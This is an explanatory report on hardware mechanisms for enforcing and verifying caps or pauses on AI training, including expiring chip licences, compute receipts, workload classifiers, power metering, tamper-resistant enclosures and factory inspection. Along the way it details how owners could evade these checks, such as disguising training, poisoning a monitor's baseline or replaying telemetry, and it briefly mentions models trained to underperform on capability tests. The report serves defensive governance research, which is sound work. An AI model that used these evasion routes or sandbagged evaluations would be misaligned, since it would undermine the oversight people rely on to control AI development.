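AI work often involves sending the same data to many chips, so each device uses one session key for all its recipients. This is a weakness, because an attacker who broke into one device could read data from every device that sends to it and forge messages from those devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device should occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent, which would expose the forgeries.

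### Rules that expire

Anyone could write new rules for a guarantee processor, so it has to check that the right parties have approved them. Each device stores the public keys of the parties with authority over the rules. It installs an update only if enough of those parties have validly signed it, counting each party once. Small changes could need fewer signatures than large ones. An update could also change who has to sign the next one.

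If the device only verifies claims, updates can be voluntary, because each signed statement identifies the rules that applied. Enforcement is harder because an owner could decline to install a stricter rule. The owner also controls which messages reach the device and could block a "stop" message. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires.

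The design includes two such permissions. Each ruleset expires, and the device stops working if the owner hasn't installed a new one by then. The device may also need an operating licence, a short-lived signed permission like the tokens for throttled AI. Each licence can specify the oldest version of the rules it works with, so the issuer can force an update.

Neither requires an internet connection. The owner can carry the files into an isolated data centre or receive them through a data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. But the device needs a trustworthy clock, because if it measured time by counting its own working cycles, an owner could leave chips idle and save up their permitted use for later.

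When a ruleset or licence expires, the device could shut down or switch to a fallback ruleset, which permits a limited range of work indefinitely. One such ruleset allows any computation on a small cluster with only a slow connection to the outside world. Another allows specific jobs that the authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. A provable-safety plan could use the same list of signed jobs and add a system once somebody had proved it safe.

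A fallback protects owners from losing everything in a political dispute, but nobody can force them to update it. Any loophole in it is permanent, and so is any approval of a model that later proves dangerous. Aarne and Petrie think a fallback would be very hard to build into early devices. The first generation might therefore have to shut down completely, which would make a pause much more disruptive.

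### A pause order from signature to shutdown

Suppose three states have to approve every new ruleset. Version 7 allows training runs of any size and expires on 31 March. On 1 February, all three states sign version 8, which forbids runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Version 8 needs an exception for existing models. A count of all the computation behind a result includes the training of the model that produced it, so a cap without the exception could stop companies from running their current chatbots. With the exception included, cooperative owners install version 8 at once. Their devices check the three signatures and record the new version number in a counter that can only increase, so the owner can't go back to version 7. A training run that has already passed 10²⁵ FLOP stops at its next step, and the developer keeps the last saved copy of the model.

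An owner who ignores version 8 can keep using their chips until version 7 expires on 31 March, which leaves time to finish another frontier training run. The chips then shut down or switch to the fallback. Weekly operating licences would remove most of this delay. From 1 February, the authorities would issue licences only for version 8, and the owner's chips would stop within a week. In that time, 20,000 chips could perform at most about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Very short licences are more work for owners, so the authorities would have to balance speed against convenience.

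Version 8 also has an expiry date. If the states agree to end the pause, they all sign version 9. If they can't agree, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of them, such as a majority, extend the current rules. Without this option, every device would shut down whenever negotiations failed.

The number of signatures needed for an extension matters as much as the number needed for a new rule. If one is enough, any state can extend version 7 and prevent the pause. If two of the three are needed, two states that want a pause can refuse to sign, and every chip will shut down, including their own.

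A single-signature rule would also allow a state to cheat. It could publicly sign version 8 while secretly extending version 7 for some of its own data centres, whose devices could not detect that version 8 existed. Other states could ask for attestations of the version on each chip, but the cheating state might claim that some chips were lost in transit. Another defence would be to keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, making it impossible to approve two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

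Another proposal, for use after a serious AI incident, is a pause that begins with strict rules. New devices would block all work above a moderate FLOP threshold, and later updates could only add exceptions. Owners would install each update willingly because it would allow them to do more. This would suit a plan that permits systems one by one as each is proved safe. But owners could refuse an update that fixed a security flaw, and the threshold would become less effective over time, like any fixed cap.

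### Four ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to an accelerator. A mechanism much simpler than the full design can enforce a pause, as the second row shows.

| Route | Security | What it can verify or enforce | Dependence on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** on the server's CPU | Lowest; probably inadequate against a skilled owner with physical access | Verifies which software ran on a job, but can't stop the owner from running something else | Low, if the chips already have the necessary security features |
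| **Firmware**, the built-in code that controls a component | Better; chips reject unsigned code, but some physical attacks can defeat the check | Can enforce operating licences and perhaps some checks on the work | High; the component's manufacturer has to sign the code |
| **Retrofitted hardware**, such as a new NIC | Depends on the added enclosure; easier to disconnect than a built-in device | Can verify detailed claims and enforce rules if it sits on the data path | Lower; another company could build it, with help from data-centre operators |
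| **Integrated hardware** in the accelerator or its circuit board | Potentially the highest | Has the best access to data, so it supports the widest range of checks and rules | Highest; the manufacturer has to change its design |

The software route relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can sign a record of the code they run. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing ways to use them to document how a developer trained a model. These records give no direct control over future use, but authorities could combine them with firmware that requires a licence, and renew the licence only after seeing evidence that the owner had kept the rules. This would allow some enforcement without new hardware, as long as the owner couldn't disable the firmware.

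### The simpler devices in RAND's report

Much of this builds on two simpler mechanisms that Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) described in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They sought safeguards that might exempt some AI chips from American export controls. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed similar "on-chip governance mechanisms" the same month, and also saw export controls as an early use.

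Offline licensing resembles flexHEG's operating licence, but without the guarantee processor's checks on the work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide it into a licence for a certain amount of work, a meter, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip once the allowance is used up. The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or time. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors, so the basic idea has a commercial precedent.

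*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that might need only a firmware update. Each licence applies to one specific chip, has a serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. The chip checks the regulator's signature and accepts the licence only if its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before. In Petrie's example, a licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second.

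Short licences are good for a pause, but the chip may run out of space to record the ones it has used. The most secure place to record them is a set of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last about 19 months with six-day licences. Longer licences would save fuses but delay a pause. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a request containing a fresh random number and accept only a reply to that request, so it wouldn't need a record of old licences.

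Because a licence measured in cycles doesn't expire while the chip is idle, an owner could also stockpile licences before a pause. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that owners prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

RAND's other mechanism, the fixed set, limits the connections between chips. The manufacturer assembles a group of chips that can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Owners can still run models or train small ones, but they can't easily combine many groups for a frontier training run. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which a regulator can change how many chips may connect. FlexHEG's encrypted clusters could do the same job.

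Each mechanism would produce a fairly blunt pause. An offline licence meter measures how much a chip works, so withholding licences would stop a hospital's AI system as well as a training run, unless the regulator exempted particular owners. A fixed set would let the hospital's system keep running, but the restriction can't be lifted when the pause ends, and replacing a broken chip is awkward. The adjustable version can be lifted, and may be the best simple option for a temporary cap on training. FlexHEG becomes worth its extra complexity when the rule depends on what the chips are computing, or when states want proof of compliance without revealing their secrets.

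An attacker could defeat limits on connections without breaking into every chip. During training, chips share averaged corrections to the model, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass these between groups that are supposed to be separate. Better methods for training over slow connections would make this easier. With licences, the attacker would have to defeat the check on every chip involved.

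### What has followed since 2024

Later designs are meant to make licences harder to defeat. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks in each accelerator. Each block checks for a current licence and disables an essential function if it doesn't find one, so an attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

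*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies licensing directly to a pause. Each chip would have a FLOP budget that governments or an international body could decline to renew, which the paper calls "a controllable pause button". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend firmware licences for the more modest aim of making smuggled chips less useful, and say that the licences are not meant to give perfect security.

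The hardware is less developed than the proposals for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that on-chip metering and hardware off-switches are still at the research stage. Most of the mechanisms that are ready help with monitoring or administrative enforcement, but a treaty would need mechanisms that are not yet ready. The paper recommends near-term investment in flexHEG and in licences built into hardware.

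American lawmakers have meanwhile focused on finding smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering adding to its annual defence bill, would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that helps show whether someone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that periodic inspections could satisfy this requirement without any new device on the chip.

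The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location tracking would require chips to identify themselves securely, which flexHEG also needs, but it would not limit what a chip computes in an approved place.

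## How could chips show that no forbidden training run took place?

A state that agreed to cap training would want evidence that its rivals' disclosed models had stayed under the cap and that their chips had not secretly trained any others. FlexHEG devices could show that disclosed models complied by counting the computation used to train each one. Ruling out secret models is harder, because it requires accounting for everything else the chips did.

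Ordinary records of computing use would be easy to falsify. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, a developer reports that it uses 80% of its computing power to run models and 20% to train them, when in fact the whole data centre is training a single model. A developer could also report one long training run as several unrelated shorter ones.

### Counting the computation behind a model

Petrie and Aarne's solution is to attach a record of past computation to the data itself:

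1. The developer switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory. After the restart, the guarantee processor opens a new log with a FLOP count of zero.
2. The guarantee processor adds to the count as the accelerator works.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving guarantee processor copies any new entries into its own log. If it already has an entry for a device, it keeps the higher count.

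Each device needs its own entry, or the log would count some work twice. Suppose device A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to device B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each device kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 FLOP, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct 3,000.

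By the end of training, the log covers all the work done since the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were random. The devices can then add up the entries and sign a summary receipt, such as "trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP". A log for a million devices would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators usually send one another.

The count tends to be too high because it includes everything an accelerator has done since its last restart, even for unrelated jobs. Overcounting is safer than undercounting for enforcing a cap, but to avoid it, developers would have to restart their chips between jobs.

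A more serious problem is that a developer could disguise the results of earlier computation as ordinary data. For example, it could stop a run just below the cap, export the partly trained model and bring it back as "training data" for a new run whose compute count starts at zero. Petrie and colleagues call this an open problem but think it is probably solvable.

One possible defence is to have an auditor inspect the data. The guarantee processor logs a hash of the incoming data (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes), and an auditor who has inspected the data signs a statement that people produced the data with that hash. The other defence is a delay, in which the device accepts only data whose hash an auditor or a public blockchain recorded some time ago. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months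 to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in stages. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to keep separate clusters from training one model together, since they would have to exchange updates constantly.

Both defences would be inconvenient. Developers would have to wait three months to use fresh data, and no auditor could certify as human the AI-written text they also train on. If the models that wrote this text ran on chips with flexHEG devices, their receipts could accompany the text, and the count would include the compute used to generate it.

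*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping a data centre's cables and hashing everything that enters or leaves. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. This would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but the developer could still use it inside.

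### Accounting for everything else

A developer who had trained a forbidden model would withhold its receipts. Ruling out such a model requires compute accounting, in which declared jobs must account for almost all of a data centre's capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes several ways to do this.

A data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days at full speed. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 4% of that capacity, so the operator would have to account for more than 96% of it to rule out such a run.

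Honest operators can't normally account for their chips' full capacity with declared jobs, because accelerators spend a lot of time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues put utilisation between below 1% and about 90% of peak, with around 50% common in training. If the declared jobs in the example use only 40% of peak, the unexplained 60% could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 15 forbidden runs.

An inspector could narrow this gap by counting chip-hours and assuming that the declared jobs ran at the highest achievable utilisation. If that is 50%, the declared work took up at least 80% of the chips' time. An operator could use the remaining 20%, also at 50% utilisation, to perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work. This is a sixth of the earlier figure but still enough for two forbidden runs. Under this method, an honest operator with slow code would also be unable to account for a fifth of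 its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators make their code more efficient, although this could mean giving technology to a rival.

FlexHEG devices would help most here, because they could attest to how much each chip had computed and when it was idle. If their counts were reliable, a forbidden training run could no longer be hidden in the 60%. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) examines signs of activity that don't depend on trusted firmware, such as changes in how quickly a chip completes test computations. These signs are only statistical evidence that a chip is busy, which is weaker than a direct count.

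A low cap is hardest to verify in the largest data centres. A million of the same chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, and a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up only 0.04% of that. An inspector who could account for 96% of the capacity could rule out hidden runs down to about 10²⁶ FLOP, but not much smaller ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests avoiding the problem by grouping chips into small pods, which resemble RAND's fixed sets. Inspectors would then not need to know how efficiently the chips had worked, because no pod could complete a large run in a reasonable time. But this also depends on the cap. A pod of 1,000 chips would take years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP but only 12 days to perform 10²⁴.

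### What a power meter can rule out

Inspectors could also measure a data centre's electricity use from outside, where the operator's software can't alter the readings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation would be consistent with a given amount of energy.

Researchers found that energy use alone is weak evidence that no forbidden training run took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the voltage. An operator could therefore do the declared work with less energy than expected and use the difference for secret work.

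On Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. This is an upper bound that a real operator might not reach, but they also found a schedule that would hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. With further restrictions, such as letting the inspector re-run the declared work under observed conditions, they reduced the upper bound to 0.059.

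If the same fractions applied to the 10,000 chips in the example, the hidden work could be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the 0.41 schedule and 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the tightest restrictions. Even the lower figure is more than enough for a forbidden run. A flexHEG device that measured only total energy would have the same limitation, so enforcing a low cap requires a device that can count operations more directly.

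### Checking what a job is

Accounting also depends on knowing that each declared job is what the operator says it is. The four kinds of check that Petrie and Aarne describe differ in how much they reveal and how much they ask of developers:

| Method | How it works | What outsiders learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated scanning** | The device infers the type of job from power, memory use, communication and sometimes code | Only the verdict | It can be wrong, and a developer may have to reveal a job to clear it |
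| **Declared compute graph** | The developer declares every operation and the data it uses, and the device checks the declaration | Only the conclusion, such as a FLOP total | It needs the most research |
| **Approved framework** | Programs reach the chip only through software that leaves out or checks forbidden operations | Only whether the job met the rules | Developers have to adapt their programs |
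| **Logs for auditors** | The device records hashes of the chip's memory at random times, and the developer later supplies the full contents and code | Potentially the model, code and data | It exposes secrets and takes skilled people a long time |

A developer could declare a compute graph before the job starts, so that the device could reject a forbidden job without running it. This works when the steps are fixed, but in many models they are determined only as the model runs. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. For these models, the developer would have to declare each operation as it happened. Petrie and Aarne favour this version, which combines strong checks with privacy and leaves developers relatively free.

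Researchers have tested automated scanning the most. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that takes nine readings from the chip every second, including power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU. The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier. It detected 15 of the 20 kinds of disguise at least 90% of the time, even when it had not seen that kind before, but it detected the hardest only 43% of the time.

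Forbidden training is hardest to detect when it consists of brief updates to a small part of a model between long stretches of ordinary use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to detect a similar disguise with a probe clamped around a GPU's power cables, which took ten million readings a second. Their classifier detected the disguised training 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the short dip in power when the model updates raised detection to at least 98%.

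The four disguises tested slowed training by 28–69%. In the example, the hidden run would then need between 5% and 13% of capacity instead of 4%, making it easier to find through accounting. Scanning and accounting therefore work better together than alone.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. It detected all 188 sessions of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour and would need a way to combine or filter the alarms.

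The monitor was also easy to sabotage. An operator could run some training while the inspector was recording the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms and still detected undisguised training, so neither its alarms nor a simple test would have revealed the sabotage.

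These results are encouraging, but they come from single chips or groups of up to eight, and the researchers tested only against their own attempts to cheat. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could also forge the chip's built-in readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware prevents this, and a flexHEG device is meant to provide such hardware. A classifier that detects training can't show whether it is part of a small permitted run or a large forbidden one, so enforcing a cap still requires the FLOP count.

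### Does a FLOP cap track danger?

Baker and colleagues say that verifying a limit on operations does not show whether the limit addresses the danger. Experts disagree widely about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would forbid training above a set level, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

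Any fixed level would also weaken as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, for example, then after three years a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a model that had once needed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

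Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also help the developers with the most computing power. Those developers would stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, so governing the most advanced models at any given time would be enough. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that small groups will catch up, but it is less convincing for a pause, because a cap on everyone would also stop the best-resourced developers from training the larger models that the defence relies on.

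The cap would therefore have to fall as training methods improve. FlexHEG devices could accept a lower cap as an update, and Aarne and Petrie expect states to keep renegotiating technical thresholds. But a lower cap is harder to verify, because inspectors would have to look for smaller runs. In the example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up 39% of the data centre's monthly capacity, compared with 4% for a run of 10²⁴.

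Developers can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, typically takes less than 1% as much computation as the original training. A full FLOP count would include the original training, but this would not help if the pause exempted existing models. One of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* therefore adds a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on training after the initial stage. The 10,000 chips in the example could perform that much computation in under three hours, so accounting would be very unlikely to detect a breach.

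In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining computation as an example of a measure that can go wrong, partly because reinforcement learning has become relatively more important. A cap could cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but a classifier could mistake generating the attempts for ordinary use of a model, because the two look much alike. The FLOP count would include attempts that contributed to training, but Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it might miss failed attempts that a chip never passed on.

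A finished model can also get better results by using more computation on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing compute-threshold rules impose duties only on training models, not on running them. FlexHEG devices could count this computation too, but the count would not show whether a high total came from millions of small requests or from one dangerous project.

Receipts work fairly well for training spread over many sites, as long as every site has the devices, because the log travels with the data. They would not work if a developer trained several models separately and combined them later, because, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, a chip has no straightforward way to detect that the model it is training will become part of a larger system. They suggest setting lower limits to allow for this and having regulators look for large numbers of similar runs. They also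 think that combining or fine-tuning exported models elsewhere would benefit developers no more than a tenfold increase in computation, so a conservative limit on exports could cover most of the risk.

Capability tests that can stop a training run would measure danger more directly than a FLOP count. The devices could run these tests without showing the model to the examiner or the questions to the developer. Researchers have built a prototype of this with existing security features. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and a model that scores low enough to pass during training might score much higher later with more time or better tools. Aarne and Petrie add that a state with more chips could gain an advantage by running more copies of a permitted model.

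AI agents that do research are the hardest case for a training cap, because they can work with existing models and their discoveries can help the next permitted run produce a more capable model. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state with more computing power could use it to run AI research assistants, which would find better training methods and so produce better assistants under the same cap. All of that state's receipts could still be accurate.

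They also suggest capping the total computing power in data centres. This would require states to track the supply of chips, but not to use flexHEG devices. The cap would slow the research agents, but it would also leave less computing power for everything else, including the AI systems that provable-safety researchers hope will write their proofs.

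## Could the device resist a determined attacker?

A flexHEG device would sit in its owner's building for years, and the owner may be the party with the most to gain from defeating it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much work on chip security has the opposite aim, protecting users from outsiders. The devices could probably deter an owner who has to keep tampering secret, but nobody has shown that they could stop a state willing to break an agreement openly.

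### Who might attack it

In their threat models, Petrie and Aarne expect a regulated company to cheat only if it thinks it can avoid detection. Any employee who knows about the tampering could report it, so the company would involve only a few trusted people and perhaps tamper with only a few devices, which it could claim to have lost. But companies sometimes keep larger secrets. Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify the company's cars to falsely pass emissions tests.

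A state that cheats secretly could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the devices, and its intelligence services have long experience hiding such projects. It may also have helped design or manufacture the devices, which would have given it a chance to plant a secret weakness. But it would still have to avoid detection by inspectors and other countries' spies.

A state that openly breaks out of the pause has no such worries. It could assign thousands of experts to the problem and apply any method that worked to every chip in the country.

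The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the goal. Stealing a finished model might take a single compromised device, while training a new one above a cap would take hundreds or thousands. A pause on training is therefore easier to defend than a model's secrecy.

### Catching a secret cheat

A tamper-evident enclosure can deter an owner who has to hide the tampering, because inspectors are likely to find it by checking a small sample of chips. In the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would need about 390 accelerators at full speed. If the owner had tampered with that many, inspectors who examined 100 chips at random would have a 98% chance of picking at least one that had been tampered with. Even if they recognised the tampering only half the time, they would have an 86% chance of catching the owner.

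The seals and cameras therefore don't have to be perfect. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the ones nuclear inspectors use, and data centres usually have cameras already. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but breaking hundreds of them without leaving a trace would be much harder. Aarne and Petrie would also have each device record when it was switched off, so the owner would have to explain any gaps.

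Repairs are a bigger problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. An owner with that many faults has a good excuse to take equipment apart, so inspectors would have to supervise repairs, or designers would have to make repairs much rarer.

Petrie and Aarne want circumvention to leave most owners worse off, but they do not ask for perfect security. With Gan's payoffs, a cheat gets 3.2 if it is not caught. If the rival resumes its own programme as soon as it catches the cheat, the cheat gets 1.0 instead. Cheating is then worse than a joint pause, which gives 2.5, once the chance of getting caught rises above about 32%. On these illustrative numbers, inspections that often miss cheating could still deter it.

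Petrie and Aarne's historical example is less reassuring. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made cheating less attractive without perfect verification. But the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses a better model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and argues that governance hardware should likewise aim to make tampering detectable rather than impossible.

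### Stopping an open breakout

Inspections cannot force a state to keep a promise. If a state expelled the inspectors six months into a two-year commitment to a training cap, broken seals would only confirm what everyone already knew. The cap would remain enforceable only if the enclosures were tamper-responsive, so that forcing one open left the chip unusable.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such chips as tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in, which understates the extra difficulty. Tamper-responsive enclosures have to work on nearly every chip, against an attacker who can keep trying, whereas tamper-evident ones can fail on many chips and still expose a cheat. Baker and colleagues see the appeal of chips that would enforce the rules even in an undeclared data centre, but they warn of "major technical challenges" and serious trade-offs.

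Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably compromise the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal because a state would have many enclosures to defeat. If its engineers had learned how and could defeat ten enclosures a day, they would need about five and a half years to free 20,000 chips in separate enclosures, or four weeks if each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips.

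There is some evidence that a state could do many more than ten a day. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of assembly lines rebuilding gaming graphics cards for data centres. Those cards had no comparable defences, but the reports suggest that factories can modify AI hardware in bulk once they have a reliable method.

A long pause would also give attackers more time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that replacing chips every two or three years would interrupt attempts to break them, because each generation could fix the flaws of the last. But if safety proofs took 3 to 15 years, a state planning a breakout could keep its old chips and continue studying them.

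### What the enclosure would contain

The enclosure has to detect an intruder before the intruder reaches anything useful. Besides a conductive mesh, designers could add sensors for lasers, radiation, temperature and unusual voltages. They could also fill the enclosure with radio waves and watch for changes in how the waves travel. In the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite, researchers had tested this method only against metal probes. If each of several sensors could trigger the response on its own, disabling one would not defeat the system.

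Erasing the keys is the simplest response. It protects secret data and stops an attacker from signing false statements in the device's name, but the accelerator might still be able to do arithmetic. O'Gara and colleagues note that deleting information is generally easier than destroying a function. Among other measures, they suggest building part of the chip from reprogrammable circuits, whose layout is stored as data, so that erasing the layout disables the chip.

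A physically unclonable function (PUF) could protect the keys without a battery. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between enclosures, and the device calculates its key from measurements of its own enclosure. If someone drills through the wall, the measurements change and the device can no longer recreate the key.

However, calculating a PUF's key may take seconds, while some attacks call for a response within milliseconds, so the device would also need active sensors. The key also has to protect something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware, or tampering would not disable the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne point out that one leaked copy of the firmware could undo this protection on every device.

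A sensitive enclosure will also raise false alarms. If each enclosure destroyed its chip by mistake once in 100 years on average, a data centre with 10,000 of them would lose about two chips a week. Tegmark and Omohundro add that an attacker could use a destructive response to disable someone else's hardware.

### What the top security rating shows

The best evidence that strong enclosures are possible comes from cryptographic coprocessors, which are small devices that store and use secret keys. FIPS 140, an American government standard, rates their security up to level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, though researchers had broken an older IBM model through a weakness in its software. Even a very strong enclosure may therefore not be enough.

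A level 4 rating shows that a device passed demanding laboratory tests, but not that it would withstand a state with a large budget and years to work on it. The absence of public breaks is weak evidence that it would, because a state that had succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. The manufacturers also publish little about their defences, so outsiders would find it hard to assess them. Rival states would probably not accept this secrecy in a device they all had to trust.

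AI chips are also much harder to enclose because they give off so much heat. Many existing defences were developed for low-power devices such as smart cards. Designers could put the barrier between the chip and its cooling plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Or they could enclose the cooling plate too and let air in through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip.

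With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would have to cross the barrier. This looks like the most promising option, and Nvidia's NVL72 racks already use liquid cooling. But O'Gara and colleagues report that nobody has extensively tested existing tamper defences on high-performance AI chips.

Existing confidential-computing products, which protect data while a chip is processing it, have known physical weaknesses and cannot replace an enclosure.

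AI companies may want better protection for their own reasons. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerator contracts to include tamper protection, and for shielded racks around systems that handle the most sensitive models. These measures are meant to protect the owner's secrets from spies. Engineers designing for that purpose may assume that the owner's staff are trustworthy, but under a treaty the staff would be the most likely attackers.

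### Backdoors in the design and the factory

A strong enclosure doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and that the device should work only while the processors' outputs match. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor in its own processor to get forbidden work approved. Other countries would only have to trust the two blocs not to collude.

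However, either bloc could make its processor disagree on purpose and lock the other's chips. Three processors with majority voting would prevent this, provided that neither bloc controlled the maker of the third.

The mechanism that compares the answers needs protection too, so Aarne and Petrie propose nested enclosures, with each bloc making one layer. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to build them well. They would not have the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could use hidden flaws in them to restrict its rival's chips. Redundant parts cost more, but Aarne and Petrie think the plan could still work if overhead rose from, say, 5% to 10%.

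Publishing the design lets anyone search it for deliberate weaknesses, but these can be very hard to spot. People have speculated that the US National Security Agency introduced subtle flaws into two encryption standards, and Aarne and Petrie expect such flaws to be even harder to find in physical defences. They therefore want rival states to design the enclosure together and justify every choice to one another.

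Inspectors also have to check that the factory follows the design. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc there, sending chips to randomly chosen testing facilities, and assigning finished devices to customers at random. Inspectors would then randomly sample perhaps 1 in 1,000 finished devices, check that tampering triggers the self-disabling mechanism, and compare detailed scans of the chips with the published design.

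Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production. Each has a 0.999 probability of escaping the sample, so the probability that all escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability that inspectors pick at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie reach the same figure, although their footnote mislabels the formula as the probability that none is sampled.

The result changes quickly with the size of the batch. The table also shows how long each batch would take to complete a forbidden run, if every chip performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

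| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 116 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 28 hours | 116 days |

Sampling protects a high cap much better than a low one. To complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a few months, an attacker would need so many compromised chips that inspectors would almost certainly sample at least one. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 100 chips over a similar period, and inspectors would probably miss them all.

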